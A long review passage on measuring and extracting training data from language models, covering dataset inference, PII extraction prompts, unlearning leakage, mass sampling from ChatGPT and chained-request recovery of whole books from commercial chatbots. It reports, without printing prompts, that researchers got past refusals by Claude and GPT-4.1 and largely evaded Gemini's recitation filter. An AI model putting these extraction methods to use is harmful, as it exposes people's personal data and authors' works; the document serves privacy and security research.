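The same danger affects every pooled test that relies on comparison items. If the suspected texts are slightly more predictable than the comparison texts for a reason unrelated to training, that difference also accumulates. Suppose the difference is 0.1 standard deviations (an AUC of 0.53) and the model trained on neither group. A test at the 1% level would wrongly indicate training 5% of the time with 100 items per group, 30% with 640, 80% with 2,000 and more than 99% with 5,000. Even a tiny p-value does not rule out such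 a difference, because the p-value accounts only for chance.

Texts from different dates can differ much more than that. Maini and colleagues compared Wikipedia texts that the Pythia models had never trained on with articles written after 2023. A standard membership score separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7, even though the models had trained on neither. By the sample-size formula, 37 texts per group would usually be enough to produce a false accusation at the 1% level.

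Dataset inference can give a false positive even when all the texts come from one author. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled one blogger's posts and divided them into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group and ran dataset inference on the other two, neither of which the model had trained on. The test wrongly reported training, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five text sequences from each post and below 0.001 when they took ten or more.

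Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to differences in subject matter between posts. But a random split favours neither group on average, so the way the test counts items probably also contributes. The test treats sequences from the same post as independent, although they are correlated. Taking more sequences per post therefore makes the result look more certain without adding more posts. Giving each post a single score would leave fewer items but make the p-value more reliable.

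Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts as comparison texts, since an author may write several versions of a chapter and publish only one. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar for artists' sketches. Neither group tested the idea, as their experiments used existing splits of public datasets. A published chapter is usually more polished than the rejected drafts, and that difference alone could change the scores. Drafts also share wording with the published version, so a model trained on the book may predict them unusually well, which would hide the fact that it trained on the book. Zhao and colleagues add that a dishonest claimant could choose comparison texts that make the developer look guilty.

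Zhao and colleagues solve this by generating the comparison texts. They train a generator on part of the suspected collection, then give it the beginnings of other passages from the collection and have it write the endings. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the originals did not work, because a small classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were far too common in the paraphrases.

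Since real and generated endings still differ somewhat, they train two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspected model's membership scores. If adding the scores improves the classification, they count the improvement as evidence of training. They report that this detects training data with high confidence and few false positives, on collections ranging from one author's blog to Wikipedia. However, if the text classifier misses a difference in style that affects the membership scores, the test will wrongly count that difference as evidence of training.

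Random selection before publication avoids these problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that a claimant can establish the false-positive rate if the published item was chosen at random from a known set of alternatives. For example, a photographer could publish a random half of a series and keep the other half private. Any difference between the halves is due to chance or training, and the photographer can calculate how large a difference to expect from chance by reshuffling the scores between the halves. This works even if the photos resemble one another, as long as the photographer chose each one separately. The method doesn't help people whose entire archive is already online.

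## Targeted extraction from open-weight language models

Targeted extraction measures how many attempts a model needs to reproduce a training text that the tester already has. Dataset inference, by contrast, can show that a developer trained on a collection but does not recover any of the text. With an open-weight model, the tester can compute p_z directly from the weights and calculate what a given query budget would yield without sending the queries.

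### Exact copies

Hayes and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. They gave Pythia models the first 50 tokens of each email and calculated the probability of generating the next 50 exactly when sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 3.07% with the 12-billion-parameter model. With unlimited attempts, sampling would reproduce 9.04% and 16.07%, respectively.

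How many attempts sampling needs to match greedy decoding depends on how certain of success the attacker wants to be. On the smaller of these two models, sampling matches the greedy rate after about 3 attempts for a 10% chance of success, 17 for a 50% chance, and 169 for a 99.9% chance. All three figures correspond to a p_z of about 4%, so roughly 1.3% of the emails have a p_z at least that high. A greedy test may overstate leakage when a provider allows only a few attempts, and will understate it when the provider allows thousands.

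Additional attempts bring diminishing returns. For a 90% chance of success, 57 attempts per email match the 1.3% rate of greedy decoding, and 500,000 attempts per email extract 4.4%. On average, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 0.8 percentage points. At 500,000 attempts, the attack still extracts less than half of the emails this sampling method could eventually produce.

Larger models need fewer attempts and yield more text. For a 90% chance of success, sampling from Pythia 1B takes 150 attempts to exceed the model's greedy extraction rate of 0.76%, while Pythia 12B takes only 40 to exceed a greedy rate four times as high. Across most values of n and p, doubling the number of parameters roughly doubled the extraction rate. Repetition in the training data also increases extraction. Hayes and colleagues tested phone numbers that appear several times in the Pile, and both greedy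 decoding and sampling extracted more of the numbers that had more copies. The gap between the two methods widened as the number of copies grew.

A greedy test can rank two models in the wrong order. It extracted more emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size also trained on the Pile. But with sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of attempts.

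### Personal data: repeated samples and varied prompts

An attacker who wants someone's email address rarely has the exact text that came before it in the training data. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) compared prompts that require different amounts of prior knowledge. They mainly targeted GPT-J 6B, an open model trained on the Pile, and tried to extract the addresses of 308 people from the Enron emails. Each person's address had a different domain (the part after the @ sign). In the benchmark they started from, 3,333 people shared only 404 domains, so an attacker with a few example addresses could have guessed many of the others.

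The next table shows the share of addresses that the best single query extracted and the share that at least one query extracted. A trained prompt is a list of numbers that the attacker adjusts on 64 known addresses and then feeds to the model in place of words. Training it requires the model's weights.

| Prompt | Queries per person | Best single query | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text before the address | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% |
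| Person's name in a fixed template | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| Name, after examples of other people's addresses | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| Name, after text from another person's email | 256 | 8.8% | 26.0% |
| Same, with more lengths of that text | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% |
| Name, after a trained prompt | 164 | 8.1% | 21.7% |
| Original text, after a trained prompt | 123 | 22.7% | 31.2% |

The gains range from 1.4 to 5.4 times, but the largest partly reflect a weak baseline. In the first two rows, the baseline is a single random sample, which extracts less than greedy decoding. With 150 tokens of original text, one greedy query extracted 21.5% of addresses, which reduces the gain from 256 queries from 2.5 to 1.8 times. With the best template, greedy decoding extracted 3.9%, which reduces the gain from 5.4 to 3.6 times. Nakka and colleagues report two figures for the first test, 39.0% in their main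 results and 33.6% in a later comparison, without explaining the difference.

The attacks in the first two rows combine repetition and variation, since each took 64 random samples from each of four prompts. Nakka and colleagues also report that repetition alone (sampling a single template 64 times) more than tripled the success rate on average for some templates, but hardly helped for one that listed the name and then the word "email".

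The other rows use greedy decoding, so repeating a prompt would return the same answer and all of the gain comes from varying the prompts. When the attacker placed text from another person's email before the name, the best single prompt extracted 8.8% of addresses and 256 prompts together extracted 26.0%, so different prompts must have worked for different people. Adding 512 prompts that differed only in the length of the borrowed text raised the total by just 2.9 percentage points. This fits the single-query tests, in which the choice of borrowed text changed the success rate by up to 8 percentage points but its length made little difference. An attacker therefore gains more from varying the parts of a prompt that affect the answer than from adding queries without regard to what they vary.

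Nakka and colleagues note that More and colleagues (2024) had already extracted more training text of other kinds by increasing the number of queries. With personal data, an attacker can also learn from earlier successes. In one experiment, Nakka and colleagues added every correctly extracted email address to the examples used to adjust the trained prompt, then attacked again. Over ten rounds, the average success rate rose from 4–7% to 8–10.5%, depending on the template. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. This attack assumes that the attacker can recognize a correct address, perhaps by sending an email to it.

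Fine-tuning made extraction much easier. After two more training passes over most of the Enron emails, GPT-J produced 73.1% of the addresses in 256 queries when the prompt contained the original text, and 58.1% when it contained only a name in a template.

A model may produce a correct email address without having memorized it. The original text may name the person's employer, and many addresses join a person's name to a company's domain, so the model could guess the address. To find out how many correct addresses are guesses, a tester would have to run the same prompts on comparable people whose addresses were not in the training data.

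### How high a probability shows memorization

Hayes and colleagues made a similar comparison for whole passages, using 10,000 spam emails that Pythia had not trained on. Of these emails, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of being generated within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The difference suggests that most of the extracted text was memorized. But spam differs from business correspondence, and the comparison does not establish how high p_z must be to show that the model memorized a particular email.

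Cooper and colleagues developed a test that sets this threshold:

1. Collect N control texts that the model cannot have trained on but that resemble the candidates in source, format and length.
2. Calculate p_z for the controls and the candidates, using the same prompts and decoding settings.
3. Choose a false-positive rate α, and let K be α(N + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the Kth-highest score among the controls.
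4. Conclude that the model memorized a candidate only if its score is above the threshold.

With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, K is 5. If a candidate is a non-member of the same kind as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. The lowest rate that 5,000 controls can support is 1/5,001, about 0.02%. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who checks 5,000 non-members at the 0.1% level should expect about five false claims.

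The threshold accounts for anything that makes text easier to produce whether or not the model trained on it. Searching over many prompts can have this effect. An earlier study searched for unusual prompts that make a model output a chosen text, and counted the text as memorized if the prompt was shorter than the text. It found such a prompt for a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues did the same with Llama 2 13B, but they also found a short prompt for a basketball player's remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. Llama may well have memorized the Gretzky quotation, but finding a short prompt for it does not show this. An attacker who tries many prompts therefore has to try just as many on the controls.

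In the greedy test on OLMo 2 32B, predictable text could account for about 24% of the apparent extraction of ten-token Wikipedia suffixes. Using p_z instead of greedy decoding lets the tester set a stricter threshold. To support a claim of memorization, a ten-token suffix needed a p_z above 0.95, while a 50-token suffix needed only 0.0000089. The 50-token suffixes provided more evidence of memorization, even though the model reproduced fewer of them. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the share of members above the threshold exceeded that rate by 2.64 percentage points for 50-token suffixes and 1.06 points for ten-token suffixes.

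The result depends on how well the controls match the candidates. In the Wikipedia test, the members dated from 2021 to 2023 and the non-members from 2024, so the difference in dates could bias the result, as it does in membership benchmarks. If the later articles were harder to predict because they covered unfamiliar events, the threshold would be too low. Training data in the controls raises the threshold instead, which hides real memorization. The only 50-token control that the model reproduced with greedy decoding turned out to be contaminated in this way.

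### Memorized books and reachable passages

Cooper and colleagues compared a book in Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author, published after the training cutoff. They moved a window through each book, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability of the next 50. They used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

The researchers first had to remove quotations from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model had probably seen many times. Without such quotations, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Unlike the Wikipedia thresholds, these have no known false-positive rate, because each is the highest score in one control book. The researchers therefore checked how much of each book remained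 when they required scores 100,000 times as high.

| Book | Share above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

A fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, was in the training data, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold. For the other three books, most of the apparent memorization still met the much stricter requirement, so the finding does not depend on the exact threshold.

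Most of this memorized text cannot practically be extracted by sampling. Cooper and colleagues calculated that the model would produce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* as exact copies of passages that each have at least a 95% probability of appearing within 100,000 attempts. The share rose to 18.7% when they allowed up to five token edits. The rest of the memorized 68.5% includes passages with a p_z close to 10⁻²¹, which would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

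Even the 12.3% figure assumes a generous setting, in which the tester supplies the correct 50 tokens before every passage and may make 100,000 queries for each one. Someone without the book could not supply those tokens and would have to continue from the model's own output, as Ahmed and colleagues did with commercial services.

These probabilities also answer the common objection that a program writing at random will eventually produce any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, choosing tokens at random would produce a given 50-token passage about once in 10²²⁵ attempts. A language model is far more likely than that to produce any given passage of fluent prose, so the relevant comparison is with similar prose it was not trained on.

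In the control book for *The Da Vinci Code*, no passage of the author's own prose had a p_z above 10⁻²¹, so the chance of producing even the most predictable one in 100,000 attempts is at most about 10⁻¹⁶. A passage with a 95% chance of appearing in the same number of attempts has a p_z of at least 0.00003, which is 3 × 10¹⁶ times as high. Luck cannot plausibly explain that difference. The objection is stronger for short or formulaic text, as the ten-token results show, and it would be correct if someone made 10²¹ attempts.

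### Searching for near-copies

Requiring an exact match excludes copies with even one misplaced space. Near-copies are harder to measure, because a passage has too many of them to add up their probabilities one by one, and counting them among random samples takes many samples when they are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a near-copy, 3,000 samples will probably include at least one, but estimating the rate to within about 10% takes 100,000.

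*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling with beam search, which takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. Each step extends each of the 20 best partial continuations with its 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the best 20 results, except that the last step keeps all 800. The tester then adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are within five token insertions, deletions or replacements of the original.

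The search works because a continuation with a reasonably high probability consists mostly of the model's top-ranked tokens. For a 50-token passage to have a probability of 0.001, its tokens must have a geometric mean probability of about 87%. At most nine of them can rank below first, since a lower-ranked token has a probability of at most 50% and ten such tokens would bring the product below 0.001. At most two can rank outside the top ten. Keeping 20 candidates is usually enough to find such a passage.

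The total can be too low but not too high, because the search may discard some near-copies. In one test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the search found about 89% of the probability that researchers had estimated from 10,000 samples. With only 20 samples, they had found no near-copies.

The extraction rate for 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data varied by a factor of four across methods. The two methods based on probabilities counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.001. One used p_z, and the other used the total probability of near-copies.

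| Method | Exact copies | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Rates on Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff stayed close to zero, even with five edits allowed.

The effect was larger for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B. Of 4,324 extractable passages, 1,606 counted only because of near-copies. A typical difference was a space after a dash. The model could not produce 1,289 of these passages exactly when it sampled from the 40 most likely tokens, so a test for exact copies would count them as impossible to extract with any number of attempts. On average, the model had an 8.6% chance of producing a near-copy of each of the 1,606 passages. At that probability, 34 attempts give a 95% chance of success, and an ordinary user could easily make that many.

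With Llama 2 7B, only 76 passages from the novel depended on near-copies, but larger models produced many more such passages. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the variants may reflect several editions in the training data, or general patterns the model learned in how spelling and punctuation vary.

The search also misses many of the least probable passages, whereas the tester can calculate their exact p_z directly. For *The Da Vinci Code*, near-copies covered more text than exact copies at 100,000 attempts, but at 3 × 10²¹ attempts they covered 51.5%, compared with 68.5% for exact copies. The true coverage of near-copies cannot be lower than that of exact copies, because every exact copy is also within five edits.

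### Diffusion language models

The number of steps a diffusion language model takes to fill in hidden tokens affects extraction. Suppose a model has memorized two equally likely endings, "47" and "92", and the target is "47". If the model fills both positions at once, it chooses each digit independently and gets both right 25% of the time. If it fills one position at a time, the first digit determines the second, so the chance is 50%. Luo and colleagues prove that using more steps cannot reduce the chance of exact recovery, as long as the model fills the positions in the same order and correct context never makes the remaining tokens less likely.

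Researchers compared diffusion language models with autoregressive ones by training a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each type on the same data, then fine-tuning both for one pass over the Enron emails. They also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model. Each prompt contained the 100 tokens before an email address and no other addresses. The table shows, for two minimum probabilities of success, how many of 3,000 addresses each model would reveal within 10,000 queries.

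| Model | Steps | 50% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1.1B | One token at a time | 213 | 139 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | All tokens at once | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One token at a time | 16 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B | All tokens at once | 9 | 8 |
| LLaDA-8B | One token at a time | 179 | 122 |

The diffusion model revealed far fewer addresses than the ordinary model of the same size. Luo and colleagues suggest that hiding random tokens during training makes long unbroken sequences harder to learn. The test may also favour the ordinary model, which learned to continue text from this kind of prompt. LLaDA-8B leaked nearly as much as the ordinary 1.1B model, but its developers used roughly a hundred times as much computation to train it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

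For LLaDA-8B, increasing the number of steps raised the count from 9 to 179 with the same number of queries, a larger gain than any realistic increase in queries would give. However, each query then takes more computation, and the attacker needs a service that lets users choose the number of steps.

Luo and colleagues found that the gains shrink as the budget grows and conclude that a modest number of queries recovers most of the memorized addresses. The table allows a rough check of this conclusion. An address that 10,000 queries would reveal with 99% probability has a 50% chance of appearing within about 1,500. For the ordinary model, the count at the 50% level therefore rises from 139 to 213 when the budget increases from 1,500 to 10,000 queries. This gain is small for 8,500 extra queries per address, but it still increases the count by about half.

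### Models trained to forget

Developers sometimes have to remove data from a trained model, for example because of a privacy complaint. Training a new model without the data is expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which train the existing model further to suppress the unwanted answers. They usually test the result with greedy decoding. If an unwanted answer has only dropped from most likely to second most likely, the model passes this test, although a user who samples several answers may still obtain it.

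Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what repeated sampling reveals. Each answer receives a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten information it contains, and the measure is the expected highest score among k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)].

If the score is either 0 or 1, leak@k for a single question is the chance that at least one of k answers leaks, so it follows the same formula as repeated extraction attempts. To reduce random error, the researchers generate n = 200 answers per question and average over every possible selection of k. If c of the 200 answers leak, the estimate is

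1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 10 leaking answers and k = 20, this gives about 66%.

One test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and a small Llama model that had learned the answers. A separate program judged whether each response implied the correct answer. The next table gives leak@k for sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1. NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods. The "retrained" model never saw the data that the other models were supposed to forget.

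| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

Leakage rose steeply with the number of answers for every existing unlearning method in the table. With LoUK, a single answer leaked 5% of the time, but at least one of 128 answers leaked for 60% of the questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods provide only an illusion of forgetting.

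This conclusion is too strong, because the retrained model, which was trained without the data to be forgotten, scored 0.622, higher than BLUR-NPO and LoUK. A model can guess some answers if it gets enough attempts. In another test, on news articles, one question was which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The retrained model also produced the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts.

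The retrained model can therefore serve as the matched comparison. On single answers, the original model scored 0.119 above the retrained model and the NPO model scored 0.037 above it, so NPO had removed about two-thirds of the excess. After 128 answers, the gaps were 0.264 and 0.123, so NPO had removed about half. Repeated sampling reveals knowledge that a single answer misses, but much less than the rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests.

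Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. A service can use top-p sampling, which restricts the model to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed almost constant as k grew, even at a temperature of 1, because the set often contains only the most likely token. Allowing all tokens increased leakage even at a temperature of 0.2. Once the model happens to choose the first token of a suppressed answer, the rest can become very likely. Similarly, greedy decoding can miss a memorized passage because a single token in it ranks second.

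Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose repeated sampling during unlearning. They sample many answers from the partly unlearned model, add those that leak to the list of answers to suppress, and train again. On TOFU this reduced leak@128 to 0.041 without lowering the model's score on the questions it was supposed to remember. It worked less well on the news articles, where the leakage score after 16 samples was 0.50, compared with 0.77 for NPO and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO.

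A score of 0.041 is also far below the retrained model's 0.622, so the new method makes the model avoid correct answers it could otherwise have guessed. This protects the answers, but someone who compared the model with similar ones might notice the unusual avoidance and infer which data the developer had tried to remove.

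## Mass sampling and extraction from deployed services

Targeted extraction starts from a text the tester already has. An attacker without such a text can collect a large amount of a model's output and search it for training data. The attacker must get the model to produce many different memorized texts, then recognize them among the far more numerous texts it made up.

### Sampling first, ranking afterwards

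In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used membership inference to recognize memorized texts in the output of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They first generated 200,000 texts of 256 tokens each without a prompt, and ranked them by how well the model predicted them. The texts lacked variety, and several hundred were copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. Many of the highest-ranked texts repeated a single phrase over and over, which made them easy to predict even though they were not memorized.

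To get more variety, the researchers generated two further pools of 200,000 texts. For one, they started at a very high temperature and lowered it over the first 20 tokens, so the model began in unusual ways but could still follow a memorized text once it had started one. For the other, they began each text with five to ten tokens from a web page. They also tried better ways to rank the texts, the most successful of which compared the model's loss on a text with the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so a low loss on it no longer counts as strong evidence of memorization. Like calibration with reference models, this removes some of the record-level noise.

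The researchers ranked each pool in six ways and picked 100 texts from the top 1,000 of each ranking. They first searched the web for these texts, then checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. The 1,800 texts included 604 different memorized ones.

| Pool | Memorized, ranked by the model's loss alone | Memorized, ranked with zlib | Different memorized texts from all six rankings |
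|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 9 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 191 |
| High starting temperature | 3 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 140 |
| Openings from web pages | 39 of 100 | 67 of 100 | 273 |

When the model was sampled with no prompt, the better ranking found more than six times as many memorized texts in the same pool. An attacker who can check only 100 texts gains little from a larger pool unless the ranking is good.

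People had to check each candidate, so the 604 texts are a poor measure of how much GPT-2 had memorized. Nasr and colleagues later generated a billion tokens from the same model, automated the check and found 165,628 different memorized sequences.

### How the yield grows with the amount of output

Nasr and colleagues prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. They counted every 50-token sequence in the output that also appeared word for word in the training data. For models with undisclosed training data, they searched a nine-terabyte collection of web text instead. The counts include overlapping sequences, so a copied passage of 100 tokens counts as 51. The counts are useful for comparing models but greatly overstate the number of separate passages.

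The table shows results for a billion tokens of output per model. The last column gives a lower bound on the total each model has memorized, extrapolated with the Good-Turing method.

| Model | Share of output copied | Different sequences found | Extrapolated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.79% | 2.9 million | 16.7 million |
| RedPajama 7B | 1.44% | 2.9 million | 11.3 million |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.45% | 0.81 million | 4.4 million |
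| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.22% | 0.59 million | 3.6 million |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07% | 0.10 million | 0.6 million |

The minimum for GPT-Neo 6B was far too low. When the researchers generated 500 times as much output, they found over 30 million different sequences, about 50 times as many as before. They were still finding new sequences after hundreds of billions of tokens, but the average amount of output per new sequence rose from about 1,700 tokens to about 17,000.

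The size of the sample can also change which model seems to leak more. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had revealed more than GPT-Neo 6B. With much larger samples, Pythia began to repeat itself sooner and GPT-Neo overtook it.

Even a huge sample misses much of what a model has memorized. The researchers took 5,010 sequences that GPT-Neo 6B was known to reproduce under greedy decoding when given the original preceding text. Several hundred billion tokens of untargeted output contained only 36% of them. A developer therefore cannot conclude that a document is safe just because mass sampling failed to produce it. The greedy test also missed 618 sequences that appeared in the untargeted output.

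### The attack on ChatGPT

Chat models are harder to sample in this way because their developers train them to answer users, not to continue arbitrary text. Nasr and colleagues found that only 0.02% of the tokens they collected from ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo version) in normal use belonged to copied sequences, compared with 0.85% for a related model without the chat format. They then found a way to make ChatGPT depart from its usual behaviour, which made it copy training data about 150 times as often. For $200, they obtained over 10,000 different memorized examples, the longest with more than 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

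The Good-Turing method estimated that at least 1.5 million memorized sequences of 50 tokens were extractable from ChatGPT. The researchers considered this much too low, because on GPT-Neo the method had needed over 1,000 times as many examples to become accurate. They calculated that the total would be in the hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text, if ChatGPT's yield grew as GPT-Neo's did. The two models are very different, however, and nobody spent the money to test whether their yields follow the same curve.

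The check against the nine-terabyte collection also missed many copies. Of 494 outputs, the researchers found 150 by searching the web by hand, while the automatic check had found only 70.

In another test, the researchers took the 1,000 longest examples they had extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had produced all of them earlier. The related model without the chat format completed 75%. Chat training had thus hidden the memorized text from ordinary prompts without removing it. The attack itself did not work on any other commercial model they tested.

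### Whole books through chained requests

Mass sampling returns scattered passages. To recover a long work in order, Ahmed and colleagues repeatedly asked the service to continue its previous answer. They tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, measuring the share of a book's words that the model returned in the right order, in near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. The table shows their main results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

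| Model | Requests to continue | Cost | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok complied directly. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to overcome those refusals before starting the chain. Shares calculated from the word counts in the paper's detailed results are slightly lower, including 74.0% for Gemini and 69.0% for Grok.

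Most runs recovered far less. Of the 45 runs in the detailed results, which cover 12 books, 34 recovered 10% or less. Eight of the 11 exceptions were runs on Claude, while Gemini exceeded 10% on one book and Grok on two. The researchers had mostly picked books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized heavily, so typical books would probably yield even less. None of the four models got past the opening of a thirteenth book, or of a control novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. Small percentages can still represent a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok returned amounts to about 3,700 words.

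The formula for independent attempts does not apply to such a chain, because an error in one answer can make all later answers wrong. Suppose a book takes 171 requests, each request continues the text correctly with the same probability, and the model never returns to the correct text after an error. The average share of the book recovered then depends heavily on that probability.

| Chance that each request continues correctly | Average share recovered |
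|---|---|
| 99.9% | 92% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 90% | 5% |

A model that has memorized one book modestly better than another can therefore reproduce nearly all of the first but only a few pages of the second. This may help explain why the results varied so much between books.

In practice, a chain of requests can return to the original text after departing from it. Claude reproduced about 76,000 words of the Harry Potter book, but its longest near-exact stretch was 6,658 words, so the output must have returned to the original at least 11 times. If a chain never returns to the text, further requests add cost without extracting more of the book. Grok's run on *The Hunger Games* took 300 requests and cost $167.76, but recovered only 2.3% of the book.

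Repeating a failed chain may not help, because Ahmed and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness that could make a second attempt turn out differently. Starting in a different place can work better. GPT-4.1 never got past the first chapter before refusing to continue, but the researchers recovered more text by starting a new chain at each chapter. They had to supply each chapter's first sentence, which someone without the book could not do.

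Long chains also become expensive because the service processes the earlier text again with each request. Claude generated about 118,000 tokens for the Harry Potter book but processed 29 million tokens of input, which is about what we would expect if every request included all the text returned so far. In that case, a book twice as long would need about four times as much input.

The cost of a successful run does not include the cost of finding settings that work. The Gemini run cost $2.44, but the researchers spent $171.26 on all their Gemini runs for that book, including those that compared settings. An attacker who already knew good settings would pay the smaller amount.

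### What providers can limit

A provider can make an attack harder to carry out, or it can reduce what an attacker could achieve even with unlimited queries. Limiting requests per account only makes an attack harder, since an attacker can open more accounts. It also slows some attacks much more than others. Under a limit of 200 requests a day, the chain of requests that recovered most of the Harry Potter book from Gemini could still finish in one day. Niu and colleagues' membership attack, which makes 9,600 calls to test one 32-word text, would take 48 days on one account.

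Hiding token probabilities mainly increases the number of queries needed for membership inference, because an attacker can replace them with rough estimates from repeated samples, as in Yi and Li's test on GPT-4.1-mini. It also prevents an attacker from calculating p_z directly. Extraction from ChatGPT and the four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested still succeeded because it did not require these probabilities. For long texts, control over decoding may matter more than access to probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues note that earlier researchers had reproduced the whole Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B using beam search, which the commercial services did not offer.

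A provider could also store its first answer to a prompt and return it whenever someone repeats that prompt. In theory, an attacker who repeated a prompt would then learn no more than from a single query, in both extraction and membership inference. The protection would be weak against varied prompts unless the service recognized them as equivalent. It would do nothing against chained requests, since each one contains more text than the last.

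Blocking verbatim output can stop a service from returning exact copies, but only of texts on the provider's list and only if the filter works every time. Gemini's service had such a safeguard. In early tests it stopped returning text after several requests and referred the researchers to its rules on reciting copyrighted material. They could largely avoid this by changing how they made the requests, so the safeguard made extraction harder but did not prevent it. Even a perfect filter for exact copies would let through copies with small changes, which made up a large part of what Llama 2 70B could reproduce from *The Great Gatsby*. And if a provider blocks only texts from its training data, a blocked answer is evidence of membership.

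To limit how much any kind of query can extract, the developer has to change what the model retains, for example by training with differential privacy. Removing duplicates from the training data is easier but less reliable. Nasr and colleagues found about 1.3 million memorized sequences in a billion tokens generated by Pythia 6.9B, and about as many when the model was trained on data with duplicate documents removed.

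### Attempt counts in court

The number of attempts has become an issue in the copyright suit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The complaint included near-verbatim excerpts of the newspaper's articles that the companies' chatbots had produced. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" and suggested that the newspaper had picked its examples from many attempts. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI put the number at "tens of thousands of attempts", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) describes the newspaper's reply that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to obtain it.

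Even if OpenAI's count is right, it is weak evidence that the model had not memorized the articles. The calibrated thresholds for books suggest that a model would hardly ever reproduce a long passage of unfamiliar prose by chance, even in tens of thousands of attempts.

The number of attempts matters more for estimating how often ordinary users would receive copies, but the total alone is not enough. If 20,000 attempts produced one article, the success rate was 0.005%, but if they produced 100 articles, it was 0.5%. The rate for a particular prompt could be higher if most of the failures came from other prompts. A court would need to know which prompts the newspaper tried, how often it sent each one and how many articles it tried to obtain.

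According to "The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation" (Authors Alliance, November 2026), the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending that month. There was therefore no final judgment on how much weight the attempts should carry.

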